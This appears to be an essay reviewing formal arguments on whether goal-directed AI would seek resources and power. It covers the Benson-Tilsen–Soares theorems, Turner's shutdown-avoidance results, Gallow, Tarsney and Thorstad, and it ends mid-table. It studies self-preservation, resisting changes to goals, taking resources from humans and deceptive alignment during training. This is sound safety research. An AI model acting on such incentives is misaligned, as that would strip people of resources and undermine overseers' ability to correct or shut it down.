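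### Free lunches and cheap lunches

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems use *R* for the resources the agent allocates to a region, and *R′* for the resources it gets back from the region after acting there.

A null action produces nothing new (R′ ⊆ R). An action preserves resources if the agent gets back everything it put in (R′ ⊇ R). A cheap lunch is a plan for one region in which every action preserves resources and at least one action is not null. The agent may need resources to start, but it gets them all back, plus something extra. A free lunch is a cheap lunch that the agent can start with no resources.

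A cheap lunch is anything that gives back the resources an agent puts into it. The paper's example is making solar panels, which takes energy at first and returns it later. Strictly, this fits the definition only if each time step is long enough for a panel to return that energy, because every action has to return what the agent put in.

A null action can still do harm. If an agent paved a meadow because it liked the look of tarmac, the action would be null, since it yields no resources, but it would destroy the meadow. The theorems concern only whether the agent takes resources from a region, which is one of several ways it could damage that region.

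### The three theorems

Theorem 1 covers an agent that is indifferent to region *i*. If the agent has an optimal strategy, and region *i* has a cheap lunch that uses only resources the strategy can spare, then at least one optimal strategy includes a non-null action in region *i*. This is because adding the lunch to the original strategy takes nothing away from the other regions, and the agent doesn't care what happens in this one, so its total utility can't fall. A free lunch is compatible with every strategy because it needs no resources. The result is weak because another optimal strategy may leave the region's resources alone.

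For a stronger result, the resources have to be useful. Let *u* be the highest utility that the agent can get from all the other regions without any resources from region *i*. Let *b* be a plan for those other regions, and suppose that a cheap lunch in region *i*, compatible with *b*, would supply everything the plan needs. Theorem 2 is that if the agent is indifferent to region *i* and

U(b) > u,

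then every optimal strategy includes a non-null action in region *i*. Any strategy without one gets at most *u* elsewhere, and eating the lunch allows the agent to do better.

Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that does care about the region. Let

Δᵢ = max |Uᵢ(s) − Uᵢ(s′)|,

where *s* and *s′* range over all the states that the region could be in. This is the largest difference that the region's state can make to the agent's total. If the other conditions of Theorem 2 hold and

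U(b) > u + Δᵢ,

then every optimal strategy again includes a non-null action in region *i*. The reason is that even if the lunch leaves the region in the worst possible state, by the agent's standards, the gain elsewhere more than makes up for it.

Suppose the agent can score 100 elsewhere without the region's resources, and the state of the region can change its total score by at most 5. If the resources would let it score 106 elsewhere, it will take some of them. If they would let it score only 104, the theorem doesn't determine whether it will take any.

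Taking some resources may not amount to much. A single non-null action satisfies the conclusion of Theorem 2, so an agent could satisfy it by collecting one fallen branch from a forest. Thorstad similarly objects that almost anyone who manages resources will sometimes move them from one place to another, and often should. To argue for catastrophe, one would have to show that the agent is likely to find it worthwhile to take so much that people permanently lose their power, and the theorems do not establish that. He also doubts that the result for indifferent agents is new, giving the example that he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them every morning.

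### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with the Bit Universe. Every region is a string of bits, each 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain one unit of energy, which permanently turns the bit into an X. It can also use one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. Each region has a weight. The agent's utility is the number of 1s in each region at the end multiplied by that region's weight, added up across all regions.

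In a small example, each region has three bits. Region *a* starts as 000 and has weight 1. People live in region *h*, which starts as 101 and has weight *w*. The agent begins with no energy.

If the agent leaves *h* alone, it has to get its energy from *a*. It can burn one 0 there to change another into a 1, but burning the remaining 0 would leave nothing to change, so it ends with one 1 in *a*. If it burns all three bits of *h* instead, it has enough energy to turn *a* into 111. With *w* = 0, it scores 3 by burning *h* and 1 by leaving it alone, so it burns everything that people have.

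The agent still takes energy from *h* at a weight of 0.8, when it cares about a 1 in *h* nearly as much as a 1 in *a*. It keeps both of the 1s in *h*, but it burns the 0 and uses the energy to make a 1 in *a*. It can then burn one of the two remaining 0s in *a* to change the other to a 1. That leaves two 1s in each region, for a score of 2 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6, compared with 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.6 if it had left *h* alone.

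| What the agent does to *h* | Final *a* | Final *h* | Score | With *w* = 0 | With *w* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves it alone | 1X0 | 101 | 1 + 2w | 1 | 2.6 |
| Burns only the 0 | 1X1 | 1X1 | 2 + 2w | 2 | 3.6 |
| Burns all three bits | 111 | XXX | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Changes the 0 to a 1 | XX1 | 111 | 1 + 3w | 1 | 3.4 |

Below a weight of 0.5, the agent does best by burning all of *h*. Between 0.5 and 1 it burns only the 0, and above 1 it prefers to change the 0 into a 1. No weight makes it leave *h* alone, because that always scores exactly one point less than burning the 0. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove a similar result for larger universes, where this agent leaves at most one 0 in a region, however much it cares about that region.

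This matters if people had a use for the 0. Imagine a neighbour who loves roses, cares about your garden and is free to do what she likes in it. She will never harm your roses, but she will dig up your lawn, either to plant more roses there or to use the soil for her own roses.

The example also shows that an agent can take resources from a region it cares about too much for Theorem 3 to apply. The agent can get 1 from region *a* without any help and 3 if it burns all of *h*. The state of *h* can change its total by at most 3*w*. So the theorem guarantees that the agent will take something only if 3 > 1 + 3*w*, or *w* < 2/3. At *w* = 0.8 the theorem doesn't apply, yet the agent still burns a bit.

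### What the agent would have to value

Thorstad objects that Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume the weights in their model and give no reason to expect a low one for the region where people live. He thinks designers would naturally choose a high weight for that region. The agent would then move resources there from elsewhere, which seems good for the people living there.

In the Bit Universe, however, a high weight only makes the agent want more 1s. With *w* = 2, people who liked their region as 101 would find it turned into 111. Suppose designers instead gave the agent a utility function that awarded *w* points for each bit of *h* that was as people wanted it. Leaving *h* alone would then score 1 + 3*w*, burning any one of its bits would score 2 + 2*w*, and burning all of them would still score 3. With any weight above 1, the agent would leave the region as it was. So people can be safe from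 a maximiser, but only if it values the right thing about their region and gives that enough weight.

The real disagreement is about how hard that would be. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect an agent's actions to frustrate people's preferences, because those preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's own. Thorstad answers that both claims go well beyond what the theorems prove. He is right, though the claims could still be true.

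Thorstad also suggests simpler safeguards. An agent could estimate the probability γ that people would judge an act not to be catastrophic, and multiply the act's utility by γ. If the agent that gives *h* no weight puts γ at 0.1 for burning the whole region, the score for that act falls from 3 to 0.3, which is less than the 1 it gets for leaving the region alone. But if it puts γ at 0.9 for burning only the 0, that option scores 1.8 and the agent takes it. This kind of safeguard might prevent a disaster but not smaller losses, and it depends on how accurate the agent's estimates are.

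Benson-Tilsen and Soares see two ways to avoid this result, so they do not claim that powerful AI systems are bound to be dangerous. Developers could avoid building powerful autonomous agents that maximise, or nearly maximise, a utility function, or they could find a goal that leads the agent to treat the human region as people would wish. But if developers build such a maximiser with a goal that leaves out much of what people value, Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that they should not expect it to cooperate with people or ignore them.

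### Limits of the model

The two authors acknowledge how simple their agent is. It always finds the best strategy, which they say amounts to assuming that it is more or less omniscient. Real systems have limited time and computing power, so they have to approximate. The authors expect a sufficiently powerful approximate maximiser to strip a region of its resources if it can work out how, but they concede that the model can't predict when a particular system would start to do this. A system could have every incentive the theorems describe and still fail to work out the plan.

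The agent is also outside its universe. None of the regions contains its hardware, so nothing that happens in a region can damage it unless the model includes a special rule. Such a rule could, for instance, remove all the agent's useful actions once certain regions enter certain states, as a crude model of death. Because the agent's hardware is outside the regions, the model is better suited to resource acquisition than to self-preservation or cognitive enhancement.

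In the model, regions affect one another only through the agent's pool of resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that real regions affect one another directly. Smoke from a power station drifts over the next valley, and a river dammed in one place runs dry in another. An agent could therefore harm people without taking anything from the region they live in.

The model contains no competitors, which is its most important omission as a theory of competition. It can include other agents only if the main agent has some general way to predict how each region will respond to its actions, whether or not anybody lives there. In the Bit Universe, nobody in region *h* hides a bit, burns one first or threatens to retaliate. The agent can burn a bit of *h* as easily as one of its own, so the model assumes premise 6 from the start. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that an agent would trade with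 people if trade brought it more than force, and they think it reasonable to assume that trade would, as long as the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

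## Would an agent with unknown goals seek more resources?

Being a billionaire would make it easier for most people to get what they want, but very few try to become one. Gallow, for example, doesn't try because he values his time more than the wealth it might bring him, and he would probably fail anyway. Whether it is rational for an agent to pursue something depends on what the pursuit requires, how likely it is to succeed, what happens if it fails and what else the agent could be doing. Premise 2 contains two claims, that resources help with nearly all goals and that goal-directed AI systems will seek them. The second does not follow from the first. Thorstad also rejects this inference, which he describes as going from goal realization to goal pursuit.

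People can easily miss the gap when they talk about incentives. Someone who claims that an AI "will be incentivised" to acquire energy may mean that the energy would be useful to the AI, or that it would be rational for the AI to acquire it.

One might reply that a superintelligence could acquire resources easily, with few drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the drawbacks are small is already assuming something about the agent's desires. This seems only half right, because a better burglar is less likely to get caught, whatever he plans to do with the silver. But whether he minds spending an evening on burglary does depend on his desires.

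If nobody knows the agent's goal, we can still ask how many of the goals it might have would lead it to choose one action over another. Most of the formal work on premise 2 takes this approach.

### A voucher for one shop or cash for three

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies agents in Markov decision processes, a standard model in machine learning. The agent is in one of a finite number of states, its actions move it between them, and a reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The optimal policy earns the most total reward, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step.

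Suppose an agent can take either a voucher for shop A or cash that only shops B, C and D accept. Each shop sells one thing, and the agent will keep whatever it buys for ever. We don't know its tastes, so we treat its rewards for the four purchases as independent draws from one continuous distribution. Each purchase is then equally likely to be the agent's favourite. Three of the four require cash, so cash is the better choice with probability 3/4.

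This assumes a patient agent, which cares far more about the purchase than about the moment of holding cash or a voucher. If the agent cared only about the next state, the probability would be 1/2, because holding the voucher and holding the cash are equally likely to have the higher reward.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over the reward functions it might have. Write V*(s, γ) for the most reward the agent can get starting from state s, R(s) for the reward of s itself, and E for the average over reward functions. Then

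Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that. The factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as the agent becomes more patient. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of three draws averages 3/4 and a single draw averages 1/2, so the cash has a power of 3/4 and the voucher 1/2.

These numbers depend on the distribution. If we were certain that the agent wanted only what shop A sells, the voucher would have more power than the cash. Turner and colleagues use a symmetry to get a result that doesn't depend on one distribution. An agent that values the goods in shops A, B, C and D at 10, 5, 3 and 0 chooses the voucher. If we swap the value of A with that of B, C or D, we get three other agents, each of which chooses the cash. Of the 24 ways to assign the four numbers to the four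 shops, 6 favour the voucher and 18 favour the cash.

The general theorem applies the same idea to whole futures. Suppose that, after we relabel some states, the futures available after action A include a copy of every future available after action B, and that the agent can reach these futures only through those actions. Then, for any reward function, at least as many of its permutations favour A as favour B. A shutdown state leads only to itself, while an agent that stays on can usually reach a copy of that future and others too, so in this sense most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown.

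Resources are not part of the theorem. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate them "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". The voucher example suggests why this is plausible, since cash is useful precisely because several shops accept it. But the agent in the example gets its cash for nothing. Suppose that rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that getting the cash costs the agent *c* in reward. The probability that the cash is still the better choice is then

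3/4 − c + c⁴/4.

At a cost of 0.25 this is almost exactly one half, and at 0.5 it is about 27 per cent. Whether a typical agent would seek the cash therefore depends as much on the cost as on the number of shops, which is Gallow's point about billionaires.

The result also depends on how we count outcomes. Suppose shop A sells nine hats that differ only in ribbon colour. If we count them as nine outcomes with independent rewards, the voucher can lead to nine outcomes and the cash to three, so the voucher is now the better choice with probability 3/4.

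Thorstad builds an objection on this by imagining that the shutdown state is replaced with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either developers can make their systems safe by telling them about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that its states are much alike and treat them as one. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the second answer, but anyone who gives it can no longer argue from the number of states alone. The objection seems right to me as a criticism of arguments that only count states. Someone could still argue that owning a steelworks opens up futures that differ in ways many agents would care about, but that argument depends on a claim about what agents are likely to value.

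### From optimal agents to trained ones

Real systems are rarely optimal, and Turner and colleagues left extending their theory to learned behaviour for later work. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. The condition applies to decision procedures with an adjustable setting, which could be a utility function, a reward function used in training or just a number. A procedure is retargetable if changing the setting can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another.

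Their example is a simplified game of Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can get a cherry or an apple. Every utility function that ranks death highest has two variants that rank a fruit highest, one made by swapping the values of death and the cherry, the other by swapping the values of death and the apple. More generally, if every setting that leads to the first set of outcomes has *n* variants that lead to the second, and no two settings share a variant, then at least *n* times as many variants lead to the second set as to the first. The 2019 theorem guaranteed only that at least as many lead to the second set as to the first.

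Very simple procedures meet this condition. One takes a number from 1 to 6 as its setting and sends Pac-Man to the ghost only if the number is 1. Another ignores its setting and picks one of the three outcomes at random. Even this one "tends to seek power" in Turner and Tadepalli's sense, because Pac-Man has to be alive for two of the three outcomes. So "seek" in the title refers to where a procedure usually ends up, and doesn't imply that the procedure is trying to get there.

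Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they improve, and may eventually produce agents that take power from people. The first part is quite likely, because developers want systems that they can direct to many different tasks. But the number of settings that lead to an outcome is a poor guide to how often anyone will use those settings. A taxi driver may be willing to go to any address in a county where most addresses are farms, but it doesn't follow that most of his passengers want to go to a farm.

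Turner has also qualified how far the theorems apply to trained systems. In a footnote to the 2022 paper, he and Tadepalli admit to using "reward function" loosely when they treat it as a description of a trained agent's goals. They cite Turner's argument from that year that reward changes a network during training, and so affects how it behaves in new situations, but doesn't ensure that the network will try to get reward. If that is right, a theorem about most reward functions doesn't by itself establish what goals most trained agents would have.

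Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, add training to the model. They assume that the agent learns one goal from a "training-compatible goal set", which contains every goal consistent with the rewards the agent received in training. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown when given the choice in a new situation.

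Suppose a warehouse robot was rewarded for carrying boxes to a gate. It may have learned to value having boxes at the gate, or the foreman's nod when they arrive. Both goals fit its training, but they could make it behave very differently once the foreman goes home. The proof needs some assumption about which of the compatible goals the robot is likely to have learned. It is also about shutdown, so extending it to resources needs a separate argument. But it improves on counting all possible goals, because developers can narrow the set of compatible goals by training the system in more varied situations.

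### Gallow's three biases

Gallow also assumes that we don't know the agent's goals, but he ends up with a much shorter list of convergent means than Bostrom's. He represents the desires of his agent, a superintelligence called Sia, by a function that gives each way the world might turn out a number, which is higher the better that world satisfies Sia. He assumes that the expected number is the same for every world, that each number is as likely to be a given amount above this average as the same amount below it, and that learning the numbers for some worlds tells us nothing about the others.

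On these assumptions, if Sia makes a single choice between two actions, each is equally likely to be the better one. Gallow finds three biases that appear when there are more actions or when one choice leads to another.

Sia is more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance (here Gallow also assumes that the numbers follow a normal distribution). The expected utility of a gamble is an average over several worlds, so it tends to be close to the middle. A sure thing depends on a single number, so it is more likely to be the best option available, and also more likely to be the worst. If an action leads to world W with probability P(W), the spread of its expected utility is proportional to

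√(Σ P(W)²),

which is 1 for a sure thing and about 0.71 for an even gamble between two worlds. The effect can be small. In Gallow's illustration, three actions that leave different amounts to chance have probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent of being Sia's choice.

Sia's second bias is towards keeping its present desires, at least in many simple cases. Suppose that Sia will choose between two prizes, *a* and *b*, and that changing its desires would make it choose *a*. If it keeps its desires, it gets whichever prize it now prefers. Sia may also care about whether its desires change, so there are three possible outcomes: it keeps its desires and gets *a*, keeps them and gets *b*, or changes them and gets *a*. If the values Sia assigns to these outcomes all come from the same distribution, it will keep its desires with probability 2/3.

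Finally, Sia tends to favour choices that leave more options later. Gallow describes a game that offers a different prize each day and ends when Sia takes one. If there are ten prizes, the first has only a one in ten chance of being the best, so Sia will very probably wait. The same reasoning favours cash over the voucher, and Gallow and Turner agree on it.

Resource acquisition is missing because none of these biases reliably leads to it. Drilling for oil may leave more to chance than staying at home, and it may open up some choices while closing off others. People who resent a rival's wealth may also make trouble. Gallow also distinguishes a choice that *could* lead to more choices from one that guarantees them. If Sia could play Russian roulette and would be offered another game each time it survived, the third bias would favour playing over a safe option that ended the game. Resources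 also don't always help with a particular task. If Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would only delay the milk.

Much depends on the assumption that the numbers for different worlds are independent. Most desires that satisfy it are very strange. Sia might be delighted by a world with seven paperclips, miserable with eight and delighted again with nine. An agent like that has no general use for more wire. Bostrom's examples, by contrast, are agents that want more digits of pi or more paperclips. If you learn that such an agent likes having 100 paperclips, you can be fairly sure that it would like 101 even better. Arbital's version of the thesis covers only goals that fit into a short computer program, which excludes most of Sia's possible desires.

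Gallow has therefore shown that instrumental rationality alone doesn't make an agent want resources. The agent's goals also need some structure, such as valuing more of something over less. Many AI systems will plausibly have goals of this kind, since people often set targets for profit, speed or sales. But this assumes something about the goals, and the thesis was supposed to hold without any such assumption.

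### Tarsney on power

Tarsney assumes less about the agent's goals than Gallow does, and doesn't require independence. His "random agent" maximises expected utility and picks at random between equally good options. Its utility function comes from a distribution that meets three conditions. Swapping the utilities of any two outcomes must not change how likely a utility function is. The distribution must not exclude any region of possible utility functions. There must be no chance that the agent values all outcomes equally, because then it would have no goals.

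Tarsney measures an agent's position by the lotteries available to it, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome. In the simplest sense, which he calls inclusion, one position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. Suppose that shop A starts accepting cash. The agent can now buy anything with cash that it could have bought with the voucher, so no agent has a reason to prefer the voucher. If each purchase is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, three agents in four strictly prefer cash, and the rest are indifferent and toss a coin. A random agent therefore chooses cash with probability 7/8. Tarsney's first proposition is that the probability of a random agent choosing the more powerful position, in this sense, is always above one half but below one.

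The second sense, interiority, is more demanding. It requires every lottery available in the weaker position to lie strictly inside the set available in the stronger one. Suppose there are three possible outcomes, and an agent can raise the probability of any one of them to 50 per cent, leaving the other two at 25 per cent each. With more computing power, it could raise any one of them to 80 per cent, leaving the other two at 10 per cent each. Whatever the agent wants, it does better with the extra computing power. Tarsney proves that a random agent chooses greater power in this sense with probability 1.

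Gallow had warned that such results can be trivial. If "power" means being able to achieve your ends without giving anything up, then it is useful, but so are birthday candles that you can get without giving anything up. Tarsney accepts that his first two propositions are elementary but thinks they still matter, partly because they show that an agent may be willing to give something up for power. An agent that assigns a value of 1 to one of the three outcomes above and 0 to the others has an expected utility of 0.5 in the weaker position and 0.8 in the stronger. To move from the weaker position to the stronger, it would accept up to a 37.5 per cent risk of an outcome it considers worthless.

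These definitions also cover several items on Bostrom's list. Survival gives an agent at least as many options as death, because a living agent can also choose to do nothing. Free information never takes away an option, because an agent can always ignore what it has learned. Tarsney thinks that money, energy and computing power may increase an agent's power in the sense of interiority, but he cautions that this involves "quite a bit of idealization". Resources would have to improve the agent's chances of bringing about every possible outcome. But a fortune won't help someone whose goal is never to be rich, and acquiring one takes time that she could have spent on something else.

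Most real choices make some outcomes possible and rule out others, so neither definition ranks them. Tarsney therefore tries ignoring which particular outcomes an agent can bring about, as Turner does. In the original voucher case, for example, the cash won't buy what shop A sells, but it gives the agent more power once we relabel the shops. If one set of lotteries contains a relabelled copy of another, plus something extra, a random agent is at least as likely to choose the first set as the second, but not always more likely, because the extra lottery may be useful only to agents that would have chosen the first set anyway. The probability is again above one half if the relabelled copy lies strictly inside the first set.

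He then proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what a random agent will do. For example, a canteen might choose each customer's meal by drawing a ticket, with one ticket for each of four dishes. A customer can either remove one dish from the draw or add two tickets for a dish she likes. If she dislikes only the liver, she should remove it, because she will then certainly get something she likes. If she likes only the pie, she should add tickets for it.

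| Customer | Chance of a dish she likes if she removes one | Chance if she adds two tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Likes everything but the liver | 1 | 5/6 |
| Likes only the pie | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Neither option gives more power in general. Predicting which one a customer will choose requires knowing whether she is easy or hard to please, and Tarsney's three conditions don't specify that. An AI's choice between defending what it has and acquiring more may well depend on its goals in the same way. An agent satisfied with most outcomes will want protection against the few bad ones, while an agent that wants one rare outcome will want the means to bring it about.

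An agent's behavior is easier to predict when it has a good chance of absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position offers more expected utility, whatever the agent's goals. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive, because a small change in the probabilities of outcomes makes only a small change in expected utility. Most agents would be tempted to seek it unless they already expected to do very well without it or would have to give up a lot to pursue it. Tarsney thinks convergence may be of fairly little use for predicting what AI systems will do if they end up in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people can't hope for nearly absolute power and ambition can mean giving up a quiet life.

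### How much would such an agent take?

Even goal pursuit is not enough to show that AI will cause a catastrophe, because an agent can pursue something in moderation. Thorstad hopes to receive his salary every month, which is a way of seeking money. Far fewer people rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to gain control of the world. He thinks this is partly because they would be unlikely to succeed and partly because most people find the prospect unappealing. The argument therefore needs a third claim, which he calls catastrophic goal pursuit. This is the claim that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue certain means to such a degree that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its power, with catastrophic results. He argues that neither Turner's theorems nor the informal arguments establish it.

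Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, also objects that the usual argument ignores the amount of resources an agent would seek. He holds that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some alternative. Acquiring extreme amounts of resources rather than none would help with almost any goal, but this is dangerous only if an agent has to choose between those two. A reason to acquire extreme amounts rather than moderate ones would be worrying, but many goals don't provide one. If Sharadin wants a stick of gum from the corner shop, a dollar will do as well as a million. He suggests that if agents could easily get a moderate amount, for example through a basic income, comparing extreme amounts with nothing would be of very little help in predicting what they would do.

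Sharadin is right that many goals are like this, but whether an agent seeks more resources also depends on how it pursues its goal. In Bostrom's example, an agent that only has to make 32 paperclips can still use more resources to become slightly more certain that it has succeeded. An agent that has to buy gum right now has no time to do that. Nobody has shown what share of an AI's likely goals would be like buying gum right now.

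A good reply to Thorstad draws on Tarsney's result about absolute power. How far an agent goes to get something depends on its opportunities as well as on how much it wants the thing. A clerk who would like a little more money asks for a rise, because that is the best option he has. An agent that could take over an entire economy at little risk to itself would do so even if its desire for more were no stronger than the clerk's, as long as it had no competing concern.

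But "no competing concern" is a demanding condition. Most clerks wouldn't take over the economy even if they could, because they care about what would happen to everyone else. Catastrophic goal pursuit therefore depends on the agent having a great advantage and giving people too little weight, and neither follows from convergence. Thorstad is right that the claim needs its own argument.

His requirement that a wide range of agents be *likely* to behave this way may still be too strict. Tarsney remarks that a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. A much lower probability could still justify precautions, just as most people would refuse to board an aeroplane with a much smaller chance of crashing. But someone would have to estimate that probability, and the theorems don't do so.

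One agent can also gain power without anyone else losing it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that they would go along with any suggestion, so each has absolute power over the toppings. He thinks power must be at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to one another, but he leaves it to others to work out exactly when seeking power means taking it from someone else.

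### Are the goals of trained systems anything like random draws?

Nobody builds an AI by choosing its utility function at random. Tarsney uses random goals to represent ignorance, and he doesn't claim that the goals of actual systems will be close to random. In a 2024 paper, Thorstad objects to what he calls "designer neutrality". We want to know what will probably happen given the choices human designers make, and a theorem that assumes nothing about the designers shows at most that they should use some judgement.

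Thorstad illustrates this point in his 2026 paper. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and he gives these outcomes values of 1 and −100. Swapping the values would describe a man who enjoys robbing old ladies, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have become that man. Adding more options, such as blackmailing or murdering her, increases the number of permutations in which he is a criminal but hardly changes the chance that his upbringing would have made him one. Similarly, he argues, a superintelligence trained on reasonably good data may easily learn that it would be better to let itself be shut down than to disempower humanity.

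I find this convincing as an objection to counting permutations, but less reassuring as a prediction. People have raised children for thousands of years, and most children share much of their parents' nature. Developers have far less experience with AI systems, and the example also assumes that a system that learns what is better will want to do it.

Training could also make goals worse than random ones. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes how. Suppose a system has acquired a broad goal that people wouldn't approve of, and understands that its supervisors will penalise bad behaviour. It then has a reason to behave well during training, and the high rewards it earns reinforce the goal that led it to do so. Once it recognised that training was over, it might seek power more openly. Both this account and Thorstad's imply that the goals of trained systems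 aren't random. Treating them as random would understate the danger if this account is right, and overstate it if Thorstad's is.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith, whose argument Thorstad restates, considers the related objection that people may seek power because of their evolutionary history, which AI systems won't share. He rejects the simple version much as Turner did in the debate over survival instincts, but he sees a stronger one. It may not be very hard to train systems not to seek power in unintended ways, since developers would be trying to do this and evolution wasn't. He is still sympathetic to the view that, by default, systems that plan strategically in pursuit of problematic objectives will act on incentives to seek power.

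An AI system might also seek resources simply because somebody trained it to. A company that wants an agent to run a chain of shops will probably reward it for making money. The agent may then pursue money in situations its developers never considered, and its training would explain this without any theorem about randomly chosen goals. Gallow ends his paper by calling for more careful empirical work on whether future AI systems will have desires and, if so, which ones they are likely to have.

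## Are there enough resources for both AI and people?

Premise 3, that the resources are rival and the supply is limited, is false of knowledge and software. It is true of energy, land, raw materials, computer chips and money, though their limits differ. The total amount of land is limited. Sunlight arrives at a steady rate, and any that isn't captured is lost. Copper lasts, so whoever holds a tonne of it keeps it from everyone else until they give it up. Factories can make more chips, but a new factory takes years to build, so chips can be scarce now and plentiful later. A government can create money without increasing the supply of goods, so a very rich AI would be competing with people for the goods that money buys.

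Non-rival goods can also lead an agent to want rival ones. Software costs almost nothing to copy, but each running copy takes up a processor and uses electricity. Some knowledge is valuable only while others lack it. For example, a rule that predicts share prices stops working once every trader follows it.

### Chips and electricity today

AI already makes people compete for chips and electricity. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, roughly 1.5 per cent of the world's consumption, and projected that they would use about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030. Data centres cluster in a few places, where they can use up the spare supply even though their worldwide share is small.

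One such place is the eastern United States, where the grid operator PJM serves some 67 million people. PJM uses auctions to set what it pays power stations to be available when demand peaks. For the year that began in June 2026 the price was about $329 per megawatt per day, up from $29 two years earlier, and PJM's independent market monitor has named data centres as the main reason for the high prices. The auction for the following year fell about 6,600 megawatts short of PJM's reliability target. Demand from AI has affected the supply of memory chips too. In December 2025 Micron announced that it would stop selling its Crucial brand to consumers so that it could supply larger customers, citing growing demand from AI data centres.

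In all these cases, people who want resources for AI are competing with other people. The companies that run the data centres want the electricity, and would want it even if no AI system had ever pursued a goal of its own. So the figures support premises 3 and 4 for chips and electricity at present, but they aren't evidence that AI systems seek resources or give people too little weight. The shortages may ease, since high prices give companies a reason to build more power stations and chip factories.

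### Plenty of room in space

Supplies look far larger over a longer period and beyond the Earth. The physicist Frank Tipler has claimed that resources are so abundant that powerful agents will leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that space may offer an AI much more than the Earth. Computers might be easier to cool and maintain there, and solar panels in the asteroid belt might collect sunlight better.

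Benson-Tilsen and Soares deny that resources in space would protect anyone, because an agent that can harvest the asteroid belt can usually harvest the Earth as well. Anyone arguing that it would leave the Earth alone would have to show that stripping the planet uses more resources than it yields. They find that implausible, given how easily people have drawn a surplus from the Earth. They estimate that a square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds, on average, about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in its biomass. Burning everything that grows on a patch of ground would therefore release about as much energy as the patch receives from ten days of sunlight.

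How tempting that is depends on what the agent already has. The Earth has about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ square metres of land, so on these figures its biomass holds about 1.5 × 10²² joules. That is roughly 25 years of humanity's present energy use, which would be a large gain for an AI still confined to this planet. The Sun gives out about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so an agent that captured all of its output would collect as much energy as the biomass holds in about 40 millionths of a second. The biomass is therefore worth most to an AI that has not yet reached space, and at that stage the abundance of resources in space does least to protect people.

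The Earth's share of the available supply also depends on which resource the agent wants. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years. Mass matters for computing because, as the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated, a computer's maximum speed is proportional to its energy, most of which is in its mass. The Earth has only about three millionths of the Sun's mass, so an agent that could mine the Sun would gain little by adding the Earth. But if the agent needed rock and metal and could not yet mine the Sun or the giant planets, the Earth would matter much more, because it makes up about half the combined mass of Mercury, Venus, Earth and Mars.

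Abundance also can't satisfy an agent that always has a use for more. Such an agent wants at least the whole supply, however large, so even very small human needs push total demand past it. Tipler's objection holds only if the agent's wants are limited or the Earth's resources aren't worth the trouble of taking.

### The price of a little sunlight

An AI could do great harm without touching the Earth. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares points out that if an AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), the Earth would freeze. To keep people alive in their current environment, the AI would have to let some light through.

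Very little of the Sun's light reaches the Earth. If *r* is the Earth's radius and *d* its distance from the Sun, the share that it intercepts is the area of the Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere of radius *d*:

πr² / 4πd² = r² / 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. This assumes that the gap in the collectors follows the Earth round its orbit. If the gap had to be a permanent ring, as wide as the Earth and running all the way round, it would take up a share of about r/d, or 4.3 parts in 100,000. That is nearly 100,000 times as much, though still far less than one per cent.

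In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky compares asking a superintelligence to leave Earth its sunlight to asking the French billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77. Earth receives about the same share of the Sun's light as $77 is of a $170 billion fortune. Arnault could easily afford to give the money away, but that is no reason to expect him to. Yudkowsky grants that Arnault might spend $77 on something he wanted, but argues that his wanting it would explain the purchase far better than his wealth would.

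In the table, an agent starts with all the Sun's output and gives up the sunlight that would reach Earth. How much utility it loses depends on how its utility rises with its power supply. Here *x* is that supply in watts and *K* is 20 terawatts, roughly the rate at which humanity uses energy now.

| Utility | What the agent loses | Does its goal favour taking the light? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: x | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its total utility | Yes |
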